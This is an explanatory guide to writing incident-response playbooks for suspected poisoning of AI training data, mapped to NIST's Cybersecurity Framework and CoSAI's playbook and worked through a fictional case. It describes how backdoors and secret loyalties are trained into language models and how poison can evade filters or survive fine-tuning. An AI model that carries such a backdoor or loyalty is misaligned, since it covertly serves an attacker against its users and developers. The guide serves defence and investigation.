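# Incident Response Playbooks for Suspected Poisoning of AI Training Data, Based on the NIST Cybersecurity Framework

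## What training-data poisoning is and what a response playbook does

Training-data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of the data, labels or reward signals that a machine-learning model learns from, to change how the model behaves. The attacker doesn't need access to the finished model, because its behaviour can change during the developer's own training run if the altered material gets into the training set and the model learns from it. Security teams keep written procedures, called playbooks, for responding to incidents such as stolen passwords and ransomware. A poisoning playbook sets out how an organisation that trains models should respond when it has reason to think somebody has tampered with its training data.

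### How a model learns, and from what

A large language model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model does better at some task, and nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as rules. Developers usually train in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. It is then fine-tuned on a much smaller set of examples that show the behaviour the developer wants, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, something scores them, and training shifts the weights towards outputs that score well. The score, called the reward signal, may come from an automatic check, such as whether code runs, or from a second model that has learned which answers people prefer.

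The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on such systems, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It describes pre-training data as large in quantity and low in quality, and the data used in later stages as small in quantity and high in quality. An attacker can target any stage, as Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*.

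Responders need to understand shards and checkpoints. A pre-training dataset is too large to handle as one file, so engineers split it into shards, files that each hold some of the documents and that many machines can read in parallel. During training, they also save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at one moment, ideally with everything else needed to resume training from there. Engineers keep checkpoints mainly so that they don't lose weeks of work to a hardware failure, but researchers can also use them to test a model during training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes taking "snapshots" at various points in training and running risk evaluations on several of them.

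Training data comes from many sources. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for another model, Claude Opus 5, lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text. Some of it comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and some from the company's own crawler, which gathered pages from March 2024 to July 2026. Rightsholders license some datasets to the company, and other third parties supply private ones. Users contribute chats and coding sessions when they send feedback or agree to share their data. The data may also include employees' use of internal-only models. Other models write synthetic data, including a few Anthropic models that the company has not put on the market.

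The access an attacker needs depends on the type of training data. Anyone can publish a web page, so an outsider can attempt to poison pre-training data without breaking into the company. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call this "spray and pray", because the attacker cannot control whether the poison survives filtering or has the intended effect. Most fine-tuning data is private, and altering it usually takes an insider. An insider can also read the filters and write poison that evades them, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers vet this data less strictly than data scraped from the web. Outsiders can still tamper with user feedback by coaxing a model into bad answers and then rating those answers highly. Vendors fall between outsiders and insiders, because the developer does not control their systems but takes their files straight into its pipeline.

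### What counts as poisoning

Zhao and colleagues define poisoning by intent, as the injection of crafted samples to manipulate the model. Vassilev and colleagues define it by capability, as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. The definition at the start of this section keeps the intent and explicitly includes labels and reward signals, because a person who quietly changes the scores in reinforcement learning steers the model as surely as one who rewrites documents.

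Intent separates poisoning from ordinary bad data, such as text garbled by a scraper or labels from someone who misread the instructions, but it is also the thing a responder is least able to see. The NSA (2025), the US signals-intelligence agency, warns in guidance it wrote with partner agencies in four countries that third-party data may be inaccurate by accident or by design. The two can look the same on disk. Suppose someone fills a website with falsehoods to fool human readers, and a crawler collects the pages. The model may well learn the falsehoods, but this is not poisoning because nobody was targeting the model. It would be poisoning if the same person had written the same pages because crawlers would collect them. Intent therefore belongs in the findings of an investigation and is a poor condition for opening one.

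Drift is a different problem from poisoning, and the NSA guidance covers it under a separate heading. It occurs when real-world data changes after a model has been trained. For example, a system trained on last year's invoices does worse on this year's because the invoices have changed. Nobody has tampered with anything, and training on newer data fixes the problem.

Prompt injection happens while someone is using a trained model. Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so a hostile sentence in an email or on a web page can act as a command. The attack does not change the model's weights, and neither does poisoning a retrieval store. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up documents in a separate knowledge base and adds them to the model's input. A false document planted there will produce false answers until someone deletes it, which requires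 no retraining.

These boundaries are not strict, though. A page written to hijack someone's assistant this year may be included in next year's crawl, and a user may share the chat in which the injection worked. The developer then has suspect data, whatever the attacker intended. Suspect data is data that someone may have altered, along with everything that came by the same route, until somebody clears it.

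Swapped weights are the case most likely to confuse a newcomer, partly because Vassilev and colleagues use "model poisoning" for attacks that work through control of the model itself. In a swap, an intruder trains a bad model elsewhere and replaces the real weights with that model's weights, so the training data may be clean. Banerjee and Aarne recommend guarding against this with checksums, short codes that anyone can compute from a file and that change if the file does. A checksum will catch a swap but not data poisoning, because a poisoned model's weights are the ones the developer's own training run produced.

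### What poison does to a model

The mildest outcome for the defender is degraded capability. The model gets worse at something, and ordinary performance tests have a fair chance of detecting it. Poisoning can also bias a model, giving it a consistent slant on some subject. Banerjee and Aarne think this is also fairly easy to detect, since an evaluator who keeps asking about the subject will keep seeing the slant.

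A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger might be an odd string of characters or an ordinary phrase. If an evaluator's tests do not include it, the model behaves normally.

A secret loyalty is a trained disposition to advance a particular actor's interests covertly, with or without a trigger. Researchers define its boundaries differently. Banerjee and Aarne call a secret loyalty sophisticated only if the model schemes on an attacker's behalf without needing a trigger, and they judged current models not yet capable of this. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, put backdoors and loyalties on one spectrum. At one end, a fixed trigger produces a fixed response. A backdoor becomes more like a loyalty as the harmful behaviour activates in a wider set of circumstances. They trained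 models with a narrow secret loyalty, which falls between the two and favours one person or group under a private condition. The spectrum is more useful to a responder because it shows that there may be no single string to search for, and that ruling out a simple backdoor does not rule out the rest of the spectrum.

### Policy, plan and playbook

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's current guide to incident response. It is based on the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, version 2.0 (CSF 2.0), which sorts security outcomes into six Functions. The guide uses the legal definition of an incident, which covers anything that actually or imminently jeopardises, without lawful authority, the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system. Poisoning fits this definition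 as an attack on integrity, but none of the guide's seven examples of incidents involves training data. The closest example is an attacker who compromises a vendor's software, which the vendor then distributes to its customers.

Nelson and colleagues also do not give detailed instructions, because they think the details of incident response change too often and vary too much between organisations for a single static publication. The developer therefore has to write its own instructions, in three kinds of document.

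A policy sets management's standing rules on what counts as an incident, how to rank one, and who has the authority to shut down systems. A plan sets out how the organisation will carry out the policy, and with which teams, contacts and resources. A playbook is a written sequence of actions and decisions for one kind of incident, with named owners and conditions for moving to the next step.

The policy, for example, gives a named role the power to stop a training run. The plan lists that person's deputy and a phone number that is answered at any hour. The playbook specifies what evidence justifies stopping the run and what the engineer on duty should save before shutting down the machines. The conditions for moving to the next step matter more here than in most playbooks, because a team responding to suspected poisoning will often have to act for days before it knows whether there was an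 attack.

### Why patching and restoring do not carry over

After an ordinary intrusion, the team closes the security hole, wipes the affected machines and restores them from a backup. This works when the fault is in a specific place and the backup predates it, but poisoning undermines both conditions.

An engineer can find and rewrite flawed code, but what a model learns from altered documents is mixed into its weights with everything else it has learned. Banerjee and Aarne contrast this with a malicious code change, which security tools can flag. Deleting the documents from the dataset protects the next training run but does not fix a model that has already trained on them.

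Restoring works better, but only under certain conditions. A checkpoint contains whatever the model had learned when engineers saved it, so any checkpoint saved after the model trained on the altered documents may carry their effect. A team needs a known-good checkpoint, which is one that was saved before the earliest possible use of suspect data and has had its integrity verified. Restoring it discards all later training. The team must also be able to establish when the suspect data was first used, which is seldom as much of a concern for an office restoring its file server.

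A poisoned model can do well on standard tests, so a responder cannot take good scores as a sign that nothing is wrong, least of all when the model is only partly trained. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models from scratch on partly poisoned data, and the backdoors survived clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. On standard capability tests after pre-training, the poisoned models scored within a point of clean ones, and without the trigger they almost never misbehaved. The bad behaviour hardly showed until fine-tuning had taught the models the format of a conversation. The models had at most 4 billion parameters (individual weights), so the exact figures may not carry over to the largest systems, but the attack worked better as the models grew.

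The NSA guidance notes that bad data can compromise models built on top of an affected model as well as the affected model itself. A derived model is one that developers have fine-tuned from another model, distilled from it (trained a smaller model to imitate it) or trained on its outputs. In a company that uses its own models to write training data, one poisoned run may affect derived models that were never trained on the original documents. Responders therefore need to consider which other models learned from the poisoned one, a question that does not arise when they wipe a server.

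### A fictional case

A hypothetical developer is on day 60 of a 90-day pre-training run. The reserved compute costs $1 million a day, whether or not the machines are working. The training data sits in 2,000 shards, and engineers keep a checkpoint every seven days. One shard from an outside vendor turns out to contain 400 altered documents. The training software first read that shard on day 22, and another team has distilled a small assistant for internal use from the day-49 checkpoint.

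| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Pre-training begins |
| 7, 14, 21 | Engineers save checkpoints |
| 22 | The run first reads the vendor's shard |
| 28, 35, 42 | Engineers save checkpoints |
| 49 | Engineers save the checkpoint that later yields the internal assistant |
| 56 | Engineers save the most recent checkpoint |
| 60 | The present day; staff know of the 400 altered documents |
| 90 | Planned end of the run |

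Nobody at the company yet knows who altered the documents, what that person wanted the model to do, or whether the model has learned anything from the altered documents.

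## How the NIST framework maps onto a training pipeline

A developer that has found 400 altered documents, but knows little else about them, can use the NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF 2.0), published in 2024, to check that its response leaves nothing out. The framework is a voluntary list of outcomes that a security programme should achieve, and organisations decide how to achieve them.

### How the framework is built

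The framework has six Functions at its top level. Govern covers strategy, policy and authority. Identify covers knowing what the organisation owns and what threatens it, and Protect covers the safeguards. Detect covers finding and analysing possible attacks, Respond covers acting on an incident, and Recover covers restoring what it damaged. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, count 22 Categories under the Functions and 106 Subcategories under the Categories.

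Each Subcategory is a single outcome with an identifier. DE.AE-08, for example, is in the Adverse Event Analysis Category (AE) of the Detect Function (DE). Its outcome is that an organisation declares an incident when events meet its defined criteria. The numbering has gaps. There is no DE.AE-05, so a playbook that goes from DE.AE-04 to DE.AE-06 is not missing a Subcategory.

The full list of outcomes is too general for any one problem, so NIST and others publish Community Profiles, which pick out and rank the outcomes that matter to organisations with a shared concern. In their incident response guide, which is a Community Profile, Nelson and colleagues rate an outcome High if it is a core response activity, Medium if it directly supports response and Low if its support is indirect. Every outcome under Detect, Respond and Recover gets a High. Most others get a Medium or a Low, but backups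 (PR.DS-11) get a High because they can be especially important when an incident affects the integrity or availability of data.

Nelson and colleagues rate data inventories (ID.AM-07) Medium, but they encourage organisations to change the ratings. For responding to suspected poisoning, data inventories deserve a High, because an AI developer without one cannot find out which training runs read a particular shard.

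### From four phases to six Functions

Revision 2 of NIST SP 800-61, the *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (2012), divided incident response into a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. In the last phase, the team reviewed the incident and used the lessons to prepare for the next one.

Revision 3 of NIST SP 800-61, which Nelson and colleagues published in April 2025, replaced the incident response cycle with the framework's six Functions. Preparation became Govern, Identify and Protect. Detection and analysis became Detect, while containment, eradication and recovery became Respond and Recover. Post-incident activity became Improvement, a Category within Identify that continues throughout the response.

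Nelson and colleagues attribute the change to a shift in the incidents themselves. In 2012 incidents were relatively rare and narrow, and a team could usually finish with one in a day or two, so it made sense to treat each as a separate job for a separate team. Incidents now happen often and do far more damage, and recovery often takes weeks or months. If the team saves its lessons for a final review, those lessons may come months late.

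Poisoning is the slower kind of incident. Suppose that on day 60 the fictional developer's investigators discover that the vendor's files bypass one of the data filters. In the old cycle, that lesson would formally wait for the review after recovery. In the meantime, the vendor might deliver more files and other teams might train on them. Under Revision 3, the data team can fix the filter that week while the investigation continues.

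Revision 2 gave guidelines for detecting, analysing, prioritising and handling incidents, whereas Revision 3 mostly recommends ways to build incident response into the management of security risk. Nelson and colleagues refer readers who want example playbooks to a 2021 set that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote for federal civilian agencies. They also allow organisations to use whichever life cycle suits them, so a team that knows the four phases can keep using them and still check its work against the Subcategories.

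### The outcomes applied to a training pipeline

The table below applies 15 of NIST's outcomes, in shortened form, to a training pipeline like the fictional developer's. The artifacts and evidence in the table come from that exercise, not from NIST. An artifact is anything the pipeline uses or produces that may be evidence, such as a dataset, a log or a checkpoint. One of the most useful is the lineage record, which shows where each piece of data came from, who changed it, and which training runs used it and when.

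| Function | Subcategory and outcome | Pipeline artifact | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | GV.RR-02: people know their security roles and have the authority to carry them out | The policy on who may stop a run | The named person has stopped a test run in a drill |
| Govern | GV.SC-08: suppliers take part in planning, response and recovery | Contracts with data vendors | A vendor has answered a practice request for its own copy of a delivery |
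| Identify | ID.AM-07: the organisation keeps inventories of data and metadata | The lineage record | For any shard, staff can name the source and every run that read it |
| Identify | ID.IM-03: staff find improvements while doing their work | The playbook and the data filters | Both show dated changes from during the incident |
| Protect | PR.DS-01: safeguards protect stored data | Stored shards | Each shard's checksum matches the one from its delivery |
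| Protect | PR.DS-11: staff create, protect, maintain and test backups | Checkpoints and copies of datasets | An engineer has resumed training from a stored checkpoint |
| Detect | DE.CM-09: staff monitor computing systems and their data | Incoming data and training logs | Every alert has a reviewer's name and decision beside it |
| Detect | DE.AE-08: the organisation declares an incident when events meet its criteria | The written criteria and the alert record | A dated declaration cites the criterion that the evidence met |
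| Respond | RS.MA-03: the team categorises and prioritises incidents | The incident record | The record gives a severity tier and the reasons for it |
| Respond | RS.AN-07: the team collects incident data and preserves its integrity and provenance | Suspect shards, checkpoints, code and logs | Each copy has a checksum and a list of everyone who has handled it |
| Respond | RS.AN-08: the team estimates and validates the incident's magnitude | The list of affected runs and derived models | The team has tested or ruled out every model on the list |
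| Respond | RS.MI-01: the team contains the incident | The running job, data feeds and derived models | Logs show no further reads of suspect data and no new derived models |
| Respond | RS.MI-02: the team eradicates the incident | The dataset, the attacker's route in and the affected weights | The team has removed the suspect data, closed the route, and retired or replaced the affected models |
| Recover | RC.RP-03: the team verifies backups before restoring from them | The known-good checkpoint | The lineage record shows that the checkpoint predates all suspect data, and its checksum still matches |
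| Recover | RC.RP-05: the team verifies what it has restored and confirms normal operation | The resumed run and its model | The model passes tests for the suspected behaviour as well as ordinary tests |

Some of these outcomes need careful reading, because NIST wrote them with ordinary computer systems in mind.

Under DE.AE-08, a team can act before it is certain. Nelson and colleagues recommend applying the incident criteria to the "known and assumed characteristics" of the activity, so a developer can declare a suspected incident based partly on reasonable assumptions. But another outcome, RS.MA-02, requires the team to validate each incident report, which Nelson and colleagues describe as a preliminary review to verify that an incident has occurred. Such a review may be enough for a stolen password, but it will often not be enough for poisoning, because the team may need weeks of tests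 to learn whether the model has changed. A poisoning playbook should therefore have the reviewer confirm only that the documents were altered and that the training run read them, and should let the reviewer leave open whether this was an attack.

For RS.MA-03, Nelson and colleagues recommend ranking incidents by scope, likely impact, urgency and the resources available. In a poisoning playbook, this ranking becomes a severity tier, which sets how fast and how widely the organisation must act. Their examples of incident types are data breaches, ransomware, account takeovers and denial of service, so the developer has to add poisoning to its own list. They also note that a quick recovery can conflict with a thorough investigation. The fictional developer could delete the vendor's shard and restart training from an old checkpoint within hours, but the team would not know whether the vendor's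 other shards also contained altered documents.

To estimate an incident's magnitude (RS.AN-08), a team has to check systems beyond those the attacker is known to have targeted. Nelson and colleagues warn that if this check is superficial, the incident may continue unnoticed on other targets. In the fictional case, the overlooked target would be the internal assistant that another team distilled from the day-49 checkpoint. Searching the assistant's training data for the 400 documents would find nothing, because the assistant was trained on the larger model's outputs rather than on the shard.

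Containment and eradication are separate outcomes, and the difference matters more for models than for servers. Containment (RS.MI-01) stops an incident from spreading. The developer can block the vendor's feed, stop the run from reading the shard and forbid staff from building on the affected checkpoints. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering how long each containment measure should last, from a few hours for an emergency fix to permanently. A quarantine on a vendor's data should have a review date, because a temporary block may otherwise lapse before anyone has cleared the data.

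Eradication (RS.MI-02) removes the incident's effects and the attacker's way in. Nelson and colleagues give the examples of deleting malware, disabling breached accounts and fixing the vulnerabilities that the attacker used. In a training pipeline, deleting the altered documents and closing the vendor's account are close equivalents. None of the examples corresponds to a model's weights, so the table lists the weights as a separate item under RS.MI-02.

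RC.RP-03 has a similar gap. Nelson and colleagues recommend checking backups for signs of compromise, file corruption and other integrity problems. The fictional developer's day-56 checkpoint could pass all these checks, even though the run first read the vendor's shard on day 22. Verifying a training checkpoint therefore also requires checking its date against the lineage record. The day-21 checkpoint is the latest that could qualify, and only if no other suspect data reached the run before then.

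### NIST's draft profile for AI

NIST is also writing a Community Profile for AI. In the preliminary draft of December 2025, Megas and colleagues give advice on all 106 Subcategories, sorted into three Focus Areas. "Secure" covers protecting an organisation's AI systems, including their data and training infrastructure. "Defend" covers using AI in cyber defence, for instance to sift through security alerts. "Thwart" covers withstanding attacks in which the adversary uses AI. Megas and colleagues propose a priority for each outcome in each area, either 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 (foundational), and stress that foundational does not mean low.

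The next table gives the advice from the draft's Respond and Recover sections that bears most directly on poisoned data.

| Subcategory | Priority (Secure / Defend / Thwart) | Advice under Secure | Advice under Defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS.MA-03, prioritising | 2 / 1 / 1 | Create new incident categories for attacks on AI | Use AI analytics to flag events such as data poisoning in real time |
| RS.AN-07, preserving data | 1 / 2 / 2 | Track dataset versions, training settings and training dates | Preserve AI systems' logs, inputs, outputs and decision chains |
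| RS.MI-01, containing | 2 / 3 / 2 | Standard practices apply | Quickly disable a compromised AI agent's autonomy or privileges |
| RS.MI-02, eradicating | 3 / 3 / 3 | Standard practices apply | Address root causes, including poisoned training data |
| RC.RP-01, starting recovery | 2 / 2 / 2 | Expect complications such as retraining | Retrain, or roll back to a safer checkpoint |
| RC.RP-03, verifying backups | 2 / 2 / 3 | Change or add to the data if it caused the incident | Test backups of models and datasets for poisoning or drift |
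| RC.RP-05, verifying restored systems | 3 / 3 / 2 | Standard practices apply | Check restored models and data for residual poisoning |

All the advice that mentions poisoning by name is under Defend, the Focus Area for AI tools that protect a network, such as a model that detects intrusions. A company that trains models would naturally turn to Secure, where Megas and colleagues write that standard cybersecurity practices are enough for eradication. This is hard to reconcile with the draft's description of Secure, according to which some vulnerabilities are inherent to a model or its training data and are difficult to mitigate. Developers should apply the Defend advice to their own models and give eradication a priority of 1. Megas and colleagues expect organisations to adjust the priorities, so this is a legitimate use of the profile.

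The Secure advice on backups is also inadequate, because changing the data does not repair an existing checkpoint. The draft's general advice on recovery is more realistic. Megas and colleagues describe cases ranging from restoring data or updating software, through rolling back to an older version, to retraining the model completely. A developer whose model has already trained on poisoned data will probably have to roll back or retrain. They also recommend deciding in advance what should trigger a rollback (RS.MA-05, under Defend), so that a team does not have to set the rule while a run is losing $1 million a day.

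Some of the draft's most useful advice on poisoning comes under Identify. Megas and colleagues give data inventories (ID.AM-07) a 1 under Secure, and note that modified data could be a sign of poisoning. They also recommend recording the changes that training software makes to data in memory. The software may filter or rewrite a document after loading it, so the shard on disk may not match what the model learned from. An investigator who has only the shard could clear a document that the software later altered.

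NIST may still change the draft considerably. The public comment period ran from December 16, 2025 to January 30, 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop that January where participants discussed how stable the profile would be over time and the need for consistent AI terminology. NIST held three more online sessions in April and May 2026, on updates to the profile, its technical content and its usability.

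After those sessions, the project page still listed the project's status as "Reviewing Comments". The page is now titled NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* and uses "Super Intelligence" (SI) where the draft has "Artificial Intelligence". It counts generative models that produce text or images as SI, so the profile is not limited to systems more capable than people. The page links to the December 2025 draft under the old title. Playbook writers can safely cite the CSF 2.0 identifiers now, since these do not depend on the draft. If they use the draft's priority ratings, they should include its date.

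### CoSAI's framework and its poisoning playbook

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS, has tried to supply the procedures that NIST leaves to others. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) includes two tables that map the six Functions onto AI systems. Under Govern, an organisation decides who may put new model weights into production. Under Identify, it keeps inventories of datasets and models. Protect includes encrypting checkpoints and validating training pipelines to prevent poisoning. Respond includes replacing an affected model with a safe snapshot, and Recover includes retraining from a trusted baseline and testing checkpoints before release.

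This is sensible, but the mapping goes no deeper than the Functions. A developer can see from the mapping that it should "respond", but can't use it to check whether it has preserved evidence or estimated the incident's magnitude. CoSAI also writes mainly about models already in use. Its containment advice depends on the type of system, and includes filtering prompts, resetting a chatbot's memory, quarantining the sources a model retrieves from and disabling an agent's tools. None of it covers a training run in progress. CoSAI's recommendation to make forensic copies, including copies of model weights, before containing an incident applies better to training, as does its recommendation to track which user inputs end up in future training data.

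The framework also contains six sample playbooks, including one for poisoned training data. CoSAI based them on CACAO, an OASIS format for playbooks that software can read and partly carry out. A CACAO playbook is a sequence of steps, each of which runs a script, assigns a task to a person, selects a branch, or starts another playbook.

The poisoning playbook has two action steps. First, the software runs a notebook (a file of executable code) that checks the training data for label anomalies or distribution shifts (changes in the overall make-up of the data). Then a person compares the results with known poisoning patterns, reviews the anomaly scores and confirms how likely poisoning is. The playbook ends there whatever the person finds, with no branch for a positive result and no steps for declaring an incident, preserving evidence, containing affected models or recovering a clean model.

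CoSAI labels this playbook "detection", so it can reasonably stop once it has detected something. But it doesn't hand over to another playbook, although the format has a step for that, and none of the other five samples deals with a poisoned model. It also doesn't cover everything in CoSAI's own outline for a playbook, which includes severity, containment, eradication, recovery and communication.

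The other five all go further. The one for poisoned retrieval data, for example, removes the suspicious item from the search index, alerts the responsible team, has people review the item's tags, rebuilds the index and logs the incident. The difference may be because a search index is much easier to clean than a trained model.

The detection step has problems too. The playbook treats a data point as anomalous if it scores above 0.85, but CoSAI does not explain what the score measures or why the cut-off is 0.85. Suppose each of the fictional developer's 2,000 shards holds a million documents, and one clean document in 10,000 scores above the threshold. The scan would flag about 200,000 clean documents. Even if it caught all 400 altered ones, the reviewer would have to check 500 clean documents for each altered one. The sample settings also point to a single spreadsheet-style file, and a check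 for label anomalies is of little use on pre-training text, which mostly has no labels. The playbook seems better suited to a small set of labelled examples than to a pre-training corpus.

A developer could still use the playbook as a starting point. It needs a step after the human review that branches on the result. If the evidence meets the criteria, the next steps should be to declare a suspected incident (DE.AE-08), preserve the data and checkpoints (RS.AN-07), and contain the affected run and its derived models (RS.MI-01), before handing over to a separate recovery playbook. If it does not, the reviewer should record why. The playbook also needs the lineage record as an input, because it takes only the location of a dataset, and nobody following it would learn whether a model had already trained on the data. Teams that borrow branches from the other five samples will have to rewrite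 them, because those samples use a "decision" step that is missing from CoSAI's list of CACAO step types.

### Whether a list of outcomes helps a responder

An obvious objection to this mapping is that the CSF names outcomes rather than procedures. Reading that the team should contain incidents does not help an engineer who has just found altered documents. Matching each outcome to an identifier may produce a table without leaving the organisation any better prepared.

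One of CoSAI's case studies gives the objection some support. In March 2019 a former Amazon Web Services employee exploited a misconfigured firewall to get into the cloud storage of the bank Capital One and copied personal data on more than 106 million people. Capital One had formally adopted the NIST framework. The bank's logs recorded the intrusion, but it did not respond at the time and learned of the theft from an outsider. CoSAI concludes that adopting a framework is not enough without operational enforcement and real-time controls.

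The case shows that a company can adopt the framework without achieving the outcomes it lists. One breach is not enough to judge the framework useless, since it may have helped prevent others. CoSAI identified specific outcomes in the earlier version that the bank had not enforced. The bank could have found these gaps before the breach by asking for evidence on each outcome.

Checking a playbook against the 15 outcomes in the first table can reveal gaps before an incident. CoSAI's poisoning playbook, for example, contributes to monitoring data (DE.CM-09) but stops short of declaring an incident (DE.AE-08), and it addresses none of the outcomes under Respond or Recover. The check takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of how poisoning works. A developer who ran it on their own playbook might find that nobody had thought about derived models.

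The identifiers also give different teams a common vocabulary. When a machine-learning engineer talks about rolling back a run, a security analyst may think of restoring a server, and the two have different ideas of what makes a backup safe. If both work to RC.RP-03, they at least have to agree on what counts as verifying a checkpoint. A developer can cite the same identifiers in a contract so that a data vendor knows what evidence it must keep.

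The objection is still right that the framework leaves much for the fictional developer to decide. It does not specify how many anomalies justify declaring an incident, whether to keep paying $1 million a day for idle machines, or how to test whether the model has learned from the 400 documents. The developer has to work those out and write the answers into the playbook. The mapping is only as good as the evidence the developer requires for each outcome. That evidence has to be something a team could fail to produce, such as a record showing that an engineer restored the day-21 checkpoint, matched its checksum and found no earlier use of the vendor's data, rather than a policy that promises to verify all backups.

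## Records that must exist before an incident

On day 60, the fictional developer's investigators need to find out what the altered documents contained, who changed them, which training runs read them and when, and which other models came from those runs. Some of the evidence they need must date from before the incident. If nobody recorded a fingerprint of the vendor's shard on the day it arrived, investigators may never establish whether someone altered it before or after delivery.

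*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes lineage, which is how a piece of data moves through a system, from provenance, the wider record of its origin, ownership and custody. According to the book, the list of URLs behind a web crawl matters less than whether the developer obtained the pages lawfully. But an incident responder also needs the URLs and the name of everyone who had custody of the data, so the lineage record in a poisoning playbook has to include both.

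### What the data was and who changed it

A cryptographic hash is a checksum that resists forgery, because nobody can feasibly build a different file with the same hash. When the vendor delivers a shard, the developer's software should hash it before doing anything else. The hash goes into a manifest, which lists every file in one version of the dataset with its hash, source and arrival date. A named person or service then signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key's holder signed exactly that list. If someone later changes even a comma in the shard, its hash will no longer match the manifest, and if they edit the manifest to match, the signature check will fail.

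A Merkle tree lets an investigator find which of a shard's million documents changed, which a single hash of the whole shard can't do. Software builds the tree by hashing each document, hashing those hashes in pairs, and repeating the pairing until one hash, called the Merkle root, covers the whole shard. By comparing two versions' trees from the root down, an investigator can find an altered document in about 20 steps. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes computing the root from a list of document IDs. For a poisoning investigation, those IDs need to be content hashes, because a serial number stays the same when someone rewrites the document.

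In guidance from May 2025, the NSA, the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and their partners abroad recommend digitally signing the original data and having anyone who revises it sign the revision. Both signatures should use algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. Each lasting change should be added to an append-only database as a new entry, so that the old version survives.

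In an append-only log, each entry usually includes the hash of the one before it. Anyone who rewrites an old entry must recompute every later one, and a copy of the latest hash in another system will expose the change. An insider who controls the log and all the copies can still rewrite them undetected, so the latest hash should go regularly to a system that the training engineers cannot alter. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest write-once drives, periodic re-hashing, and a rule that more than one person must approve any change to a dataset.

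The agencies recommend verifying the database's certificate each time a training run opens the database. If the check fails, the developer should abort training and audit the whole database. This rule is easy to follow at the start of a run, when aborting loses no training progress.

None of this shows that the data was clean to begin with. A matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since someone hashed it. If one of the vendor's employees altered the 400 documents before delivery, the shard will still match its manifest. The match is useful even then, because it directs the investigation towards the vendor and away from the developer's own storage. A signature has a similar limit, since it identifies only a key, which someone may have stolen.

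Hashing helps less with web data. Some public datasets are lists of links, and anyone who buys an expired domain on the list controls what later users download from it. The agencies estimate that an effective attack on one such dataset could cost as little as $60. If the curators publish a hash beside each link, a downloader can detect the substitution. An ordinary web crawl has no original version to compare against. The developer first hashes a page when crawling it, so if someone poisoned the page the day before, the hash will match the poisoned version.

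Developers also change data themselves when they filter it and remove duplicates. Banerjee and Aarne recommend logging every such transformation, so that investigators can work out which step introduced the poison. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) also recommends logging approvals, including waivers for particular data sources. If a manager exempted the vendor's files from a filter, the log shows responders who granted the exemption and when.

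### Which run read it, and when

A manifest records which data was available to a run, but not which data the run read. The data loader, the part of the training software that feeds documents to the model, shuffles them into a pseudo-random order that depends on a starting number called a seed. With the manifest, the seed, and the loader's code and settings, an engineer can recompute which documents the model should have seen at each step.

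Real runs depart from the plan, though, because machines crash and engineers skip troublesome batches or change the data mix halfway through. The loader should also log what it actually read. The ledger in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* has an entry for each training step, or for selected checkpoints, with the step number, the IDs of the documents in the batch, test results and a code that commits the developer to the updated weights. A hash chain links the entries.

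Such a log is small. If the fictional developer's 2,000 shards hold a million documents each, a 32-byte hash for every document comes to 64 gigabytes. The log could also save a week of training. The run first read the vendor's shard on day 22, but it may not have reached any of the 400 altered documents until, say, day 30. In that case, the day-28 checkpoint would not have been trained on them. The team could use that checkpoint only after confirming that everything else the run had read from the vendor by day 28 was clean, but with a log of shards alone, it wouldn't know it had this option.

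To repeat or check any of this, investigators need the rest of the run's settings. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists dataset hashes and sampling rules, the exact version of the training code, the software environment, the seeds, the hardware drivers, a checksum of the logs and hashes of the outputs. It proposes signing these records and binding them to the hash of the resulting model, and says developers rarely do this today.

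A log written by the training software is only as trustworthy as that software. Someone who controls the job could feed it extra documents and leave them out of the log, and the checks in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* do not verify that the training ran as recorded. Liu and Sharma (2026) try to prevent this in *Training Witnesses*. For every update, their system stores a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after, and a hash of the batch. It then replays a random selection of updates to check that the declared data and code produce the recorded weights, which they would not if the run had used unlogged data. A verifier can also check whether a run used a particular document.

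On a model with 2 billion parameters, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Liu and Sharma did not test larger models, and their practical version assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with the program that signs the records. The same overhead would add about 17 days and $17 million to the fictional run. At that price, most developers would probably use ordinary logs instead.

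### Which models came from the run

As with data, when the training software saves a checkpoint, it should hash the weights and everything else needed to resume, and sign a short manifest that names the previous checkpoint and the current position in the data log. A responder can then show that the file labelled "day 21" was the one saved on that day, and identify the data used in the run up to that point.

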